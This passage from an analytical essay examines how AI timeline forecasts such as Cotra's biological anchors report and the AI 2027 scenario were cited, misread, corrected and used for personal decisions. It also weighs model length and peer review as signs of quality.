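| Karnofsky's Cold Takes post | Biological anchors | The most informative forecast, but less reliable because of its many assumptions | No |
| Epoch AI's summary | Biological anchors | "still just a draft" | No |
| Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review | Biological anchors | Gives the original median of 2052 and explains why it now looks too late | No |
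| 80,000 Hours | AI 2027 | "how we might get from the present to AGI by 2027" | Probably not |
| Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* | AI 2027 | "a detailed, narrative prediction of the next few years of AI development" | No, since it gives no forecast date |
| AXRP | AI 2027 | Asks whether the forecast is still 2027, and by how much it could be wrong | No |

None of the six clearly fails. The closest is the introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. It mentions AGI by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030 without adding that the authors' median dates were later. The word "might" presents this as a possibility, but a new reader could easily assume that the authors expected AGI in 2027.

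Six documents are far too few to estimate how often people overstated the forecasts, and they are not a random sample. Specialists wrote all six, and some, such as Karnofsky and Alexander, had worked with the people who wrote one of the reports. None of the six is an academic paper, a government report or a news story. Writers of those would have been less likely to know about the caveats and corrections, so finding no overstatement in these six is little evidence about how those writers treated the forecasts.

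Lifland said that journalists had attributed some of his results to Kokotajlo. The front page for the group's model originally showed results based on Lifland's estimates, and the label next to the graphs named him. He thought journalists made the mistake because Kokotajlo was better known, and that it was safer to display Kokotajlo's results instead. The mistake mattered because, in the forecasts Lifland gave in the interview, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was 2029 and his own was 2032.

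Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate quotation. Lifland's median dates were 2032 for an automated coder and 2035 for AGI, which he defined as AI that beats top human experts at almost all mental work. His median for the gap between them was only about 1.25 years, so a journalist who subtracted one date from the other would have more than doubled his estimate. The figures differ because medians, unlike averages, do not necessarily add up. When two waiting times both have a small chance of being very long, the median of their total is usually longer than the sum of their medians.

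### What the year in the title meant

The scenario's title, more than any citation, made 2027 look like the authors' forecast. Lifland told AXRP that the title was part of why people focused on the date more than the team expected. Some took the year as an exact prediction, and others were annoyed to learn that it was not the authors' median. He still thought many readers had moved in the right direction by coming to believe that AGI might arrive soon.

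Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing in 2024 but had moved to 2028 by publication. The team considered moving the events back a year but decided this would take a lot of work without changing the scenario's implications. It disclosed the later median in the first footnote on the website. Kokotajlo also explained the difference to Kevin Roose, a host of Hard Fork, and later said he had not expected people to make so much of it.

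A scenario's date can reasonably be earlier than its author's median. AI Futures Project gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and major public unrest, each of which has a 30% chance of happening and would delay AI. A scenario that included only likely events would leave out all three. But if the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. A scenario built from the most likely outcome at each step therefore has fewer setbacks than its author expects.

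Lifland thought the team may have gone too far in this direction and should have included more surprising events. He also said they wrote two endings partly to avoid seeming confident in either. They had considered some details quite unlikely. For example, he recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% probability to the particular goals the AI systems develop in the story.

The team's bets also indicate how confident it was. It bet $100 at even odds that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2028, which is a good bet only for someone who thinks the probability is above 50%. Kokotajlo's forecast supported the bet, but Lifland's overall median of 2030 did not.

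A second bet set a much harder test. The team would win $800 if AI 2027 proved at least as accurate as Kokotajlo's earlier essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, and would pay $100 if it didn't, so it would break even with an 11% chance of winning. The team member who announced the bet in a blog post disagreed with Kokotajlo and joked that the team was giving money away, apparently believing the chance was lower than 11%. The earlier essay had been unusually accurate, but few readers who saw only the new scenario's title and graphs would have guessed that the team had such doubts.

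### How much the story depended on the model

titotal thought the combination of a gripping story and "seemingly-rigorous research" might explain why people took AI 2027 so seriously. A casual reader, he argued, would see the graphs and assume that the dates came from well-founded extrapolation or a good understanding of what drives AI progress. He believed neither was true. He had no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise, but he objected to treating them as rigorous research and promoting them on podcasts.

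The authors denied that they had overclaimed. The front page said only that the scenario was "informed by" trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback and other evidence. A box on the same page began "We have set ourselves an impossible task" and compared the project to predicting how a third world war would go. Two later boxes warned that the authors became less certain as the story went on. They conceded that the timelines write-up had no equally clear warning, but thought the graph at the top might have conveyed some of the uncertainty because it showed three forecasts with quite different medians.

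Oliver Habryka defended the project differently, arguing that the curve-fitting had little to do with why almost anyone involved believed what they did. He saw the timelines model as a quick check that the story was not crazy, much like a rough calculation in the middle of a blog post. He thought people who forecast something this complicated rely on a mental picture that covers far more than a formal model can. He wondered whether leaving out the supplements would have been better, and thought they should ideally have opened with an explanation of their role.

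This answers the complaint that a bug in the model undermines the scenario, but it strengthens titotal's complaint about presentation. Another commenter reported that most people they had talked to outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear that the model had not generated the story. If the model was only a rough check, these readers had given it a role its authors never intended.

Kokotajlo thought Habryka's account was closer to the truth than the commenter's but undersold the supplements. After comparing memories with Lifland, he described a different relationship for each one:

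- The team took the compute forecast, first made in early 2024, directly into the scenario.
- Early work on the AI systems' goals decided which goals they have in the story.
- The security forecast confirmed that the theft of an AI model was likely and influenced details such as cyberattacks.
- The timelines model began as a crude calculation that helped to set the original date. The later version mostly served as a check, although he said they would have rewritten the story if it had made 2027 look implausible.

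The model also changed at least one author's mind. Lifland told AXRP that his median for AGI had been in the mid-2030s a year before publication, and that working on the simple timelines forecast had brought it forward to about 2031. The model was not the only cause, since METR's time-horizon data came out in the same period. Kokotajlo's median moved later, from 2027 to 2028, partly because of the modelling. Habryka was therefore right that the authors did not get their views from the model alone, but it did help change Lifland's view.

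### Whether the corrections spread

The AI 2027 team acknowledged the weakness of its accelerating growth curve within weeks. Peter Johnson, who posted on Reddit as Mambo-12345 and also wrote the nanosecond test, had complained that the model would predict AGI within a few years even from "a sloth with an abacus". AI Futures Project admitted that its implementation of the curve was quick and dirty, and agreed to make clearer how heavily the curve influenced its conclusions. It said so near the end of a long blog post about podcasts, bets and memes. Almost a million people had visited the scenario's website by then, and there is no reason to think many of them read the post.

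The first revised forecast appeared in June 2025 and generally moved the dates a year or two later. Lifland called it the May 2025 update, but titotal noticed that it went onto the website only on 8 June. By then titotal had written most of his critique, which he published eleven days later with a short section on the update. He pointed out that the updated model was not the one that had gone viral. A video about AI 2027 already had millions of views, and revising the model would not change what those viewers remembered.

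The team made its clearest statements later in the year. On 22 November, nearly eight months after publication, it added a note to the scenario's website explaining that nobody knows exactly when AGI will arrive, that 2027 had been the authors' most likely year, and that their medians had been somewhat later. The note repeated the substance of the original footnote more clearly. By December, the team had also added a disclaimer to the timelines forecast, stating that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and involves high levels of uncertainty".

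The November note corrected a misunderstanding about what the authors had believed in April. It linked to a page with more detail on their views but did not give the corrected model's later date. A reader who saw only the note would have learned that 2027 was not the median, but not that the team had found mistakes in its calculation.

Of the three descriptions of AI 2027 in the table, only AXRP gave later dates. Filan had read titotal's critique and the authors' response before the interview, and asked Lifland what he now believed. Lifland said that his and Kokotajlo's medians had both moved roughly one to three years later, but that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The most likely year for both was still around 2028 or 2029.

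Even this careful exchange was partly out of date when it appeared. Lifland warned during the recording that recent AI progress might already have made the dates he forecast somewhat too late. The episode came out in August 2026, the same month as the group's next set of forecasts. He told listeners where to find the current figures, which is more useful than a single corrected date because the group revises its views every few months.

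The introductions by 80,000 Hours and Asterisk did not mention a revised forecast, but neither had made a claim about the model that needed correcting. Both were introducing Kokotajlo and described the scenario, whose events still happen in 2027 regardless of the model's current forecast. Most people refer to AI 2027 as a story, and the team corrected the model behind it but left the story and its title unchanged, which may be why the corrections spread so poorly.

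Cotra's 2022 update moved her own median to about 2040, but when critics returned to the biological anchors report in 2026, they mostly argued about the original date of around 2050. That date is a fair basis for judging the 2020 model, but a less fair one for judging Cotra as a forecaster, because she had moved ten years in the right direction long before most of the evidence came in.

### Whether to act on a flawed model

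titotal's strongest objection was to people basing life decisions on models like this one, which he said he had seen happen. In physics, he wrote, people want a model to have a strong theoretical justification or a good fit to existing data before they act on it, and he thought this one had neither. He advised making plans that would work however AI develops, and avoiding actions that would go badly wrong if the forecast did.

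He did not describe the decisions he had seen. A defender of AI 2027 on LessWrong looked for examples and found people who had moved into AI safety careers, saved more, saved less to donate, or put off having children, starting a PhD or buying a house. The defender considered all of these reasonable precautions and thought none would do irreversible damage if AI came late. That seems right for a few years of extra saving, but not for postponing children, since some people who wait will find that they can no longer have them.

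Lifland and his colleagues replied that people cannot avoid relying on some view of when AGI will arrive. Somebody who starts law school accepts high costs now for benefits over a whole career, which makes sense only if AGI is not about to transform the profession. Ignoring AGI because it is speculative means assuming it is far away. Lifland would rather combine an explicit model with his judgement than use judgement alone, and he had come to think his formal models were much better than his earlier guesses.

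They also agreed with much of titotal's advice about caution, but argued that "extreme uncertainty" is too vague to act on. It could mean giving AGI an equal chance of arriving in each of the next thousand years, which would justify ignoring it for now, or it could mean taking seriously the executives and researchers at AI companies who expect it within a few years. Some people prefer to choose the plan with the least bad worst case across a range of plausible forecasts, but they still have to decide which forecasts are plausible.

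How much an error in the model matters depends on the decision. Suppose that someone is considering whether to skip a long degree. Let L be what they lose by skipping it if AI comes late, and S what they lose by taking it if AI comes soon. Skipping is the better choice if the probability that AI comes soon is greater than:

L ÷ (L + S)

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. The corrections to Lifland's time-horizon method lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%, so they would reverse the decision of anybody who relied on that figure alone. If wrongly skipping the degree would be three times as bad as wrongly taking it, the threshold is 75%, and neither estimate justifies skipping it. If going without a precaution that turned out to be needed would do nine times as much harm as taking it needlessly, the threshold is 10%, and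 both estimates justify taking it.

The corrections also matter less to people who consult several models. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recommended using a wide range of models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving AI 2027 very little weight. If someone gave it 10% of the weight, the fall from 55% to 30% would lower their overall probability by 2.5 percentage points. Consulting several models is probably the best practical answer to titotal's complaint, since it lets people use a weak model without depending on it.

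Another commenter argued that a poor model is not always better than none, and gave two examples from economics. Paul Samuelson repeatedly predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake that of the United States. Politicians used an influential paper linking high government debt to slow growth to argue for austerity in Europe, but the paper became much less convincing after other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. In both cases a formal model gave people more confidence in a doubtful claim. The commenter thought common sense, or a good explanation of how the world works, could sometimes be a better guide.

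The LessWrong defender argued that robust plans may not exist in AI policy. Someone who expects AGI in a few years might take a job in state government immediately, while someone who expects it in 30 years would do better to build up expertise first. A compromise could be a poor choice in both cases. The defender also argued that waiting for better evidence is risky, because a good model takes years to build and test, and the time to act may have passed by then. These are good reasons to make some estimate, but they do not show how much anyone should trust this particular one. Most of the precautions on the defender's list would make sense for anyone who thinks AGI has a substantial chance of arriving within a few decades, and people can hold that view without a model of superhuman coders arriving in 2027.

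A commenter who had spent over a decade forecasting new technologies put AI 2027 easily in the top 1% of forecasting reports. Executives and investors pay about $5,000 for a single report, and the commenter had found most of them very bad. But the commenter added that people who simply believe such a report's conclusion tend to regret it, and that a good report helps them see which assumptions matter and what would follow if those assumptions changed.

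Forecasters can also publish their analysis without a headline number. In 2015, one forecaster had to estimate the size of the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold, so the forecaster told readers this and gave them a flowchart of possible developments and how to respond to each. The same forecaster thought Cotra's estimate might have been useful in private but had too many caveats to be worth publishing. But a forecast without a date is harder for critics to test and less useful to a funder such as Open Philanthropy.

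### Length and peer review as signs of quality

Readers who can't check a model have to judge it by other signs, and a LessWrong commenter argued in 2026 that the length of Cotra's report was a misleading one. The commenter retold an old story about an engineer who fixes a factory's machine by making one chalk mark where the fault is, then bills $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. In the commenter's view, any bureaucracy can order a 169-page report with equations and graphs, and the person who writes it may sincerely arrive at a conclusion that does not shock the bureaucracy. The commenter argued that getting the right answer takes a kind of knowledge that is hard to write down, and that Yudkowsky's dialogue was a better attempt to convey it.

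The LessWrong critic of Cotra's report used arithmetic to explain why more analysis may not help. An estimate that multiplies five quantities, each typically wrong by a factor of 2, will typically be wrong by a factor of about 4.7, because some of the errors cancel. The critic estimated the number of car dealerships in the United States this way and was wrong by a factor of ten. The method works only if every quantity is roughly right. If one of the five is typically wrong by a factor of 100, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about 120, and perfecting the other four would reduce that only to 100. Careful work on chip prices therefore cannot make up for not knowing how much computation transformative AI needs.

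The length of a report is therefore poor evidence that its answer is right. But Cotra used many of those pages to set out assumptions that other people could change, which nobody can do with a dialogue. Crox, for example, changed the growth rates in Davidson's version of the model. The commenter also wrote that readers should care only whether each step is valid and the final answer is accurate. By that standard Yudkowsky's dialogue has a mixed record, since his conclusion has held up better than his reasons.

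Peer review is the more usual sign of quality. David Thorstad, a philosopher who blogs at Reflective Altruism, has argued that effective altruists rely too heavily on work that has not been peer reviewed. *Blog update* outlines his series on how the movement forms its beliefs, which also covers money, publication practices and deference to authority. In 2023 he wrote that very few readers can tell whether a technical article is sound, so they need experts who can speak freely and can stop publication. He argued that forum comments come too late and from people who may know little about the subject.

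Open Philanthropy commissioned academic reviews of some of its better-known reports. Thorstad says that not all of these reviews were enthusiastic and that the foundation did not always act on them. He had never heard of it scrapping a report after a negative review, and he suspected that reviewers softened their criticism because the authors knew who they were and the foundation was paying them. His comments are about the foundation's reports in general, so they don't show that it ignored criticism of Cotra's, but they are a reason not to assume that a report passed review just because it was reviewed.

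Some of Thorstad's evidence for peer review is less helpful here. He cited a survey in which 93% of researchers disagreed that peer review is unnecessary, and studies in which papers and grant proposals that reviewers rated highly later received more citations. But a citation shows that other people used a piece of work, not that it was correct, so these studies don't settle whether peer review would catch errors in influential forecasts. Reviewers in the BMJ trials also missed most of the errors researchers had planted.

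Thorstad acknowledged that his blog posts took him about four hours each, were often on subjects outside his expertise, and appeared without anyone vetting them, whereas his papers took about four months each and went through intensive review. The two timelines models fall somewhere in between, since they took far more work than a blog post but no editor had to approve them. A newspaper or government report could make this clear in one sentence by calling the source an unrefereed draft or an informal model and giving the range of dates along with the median.
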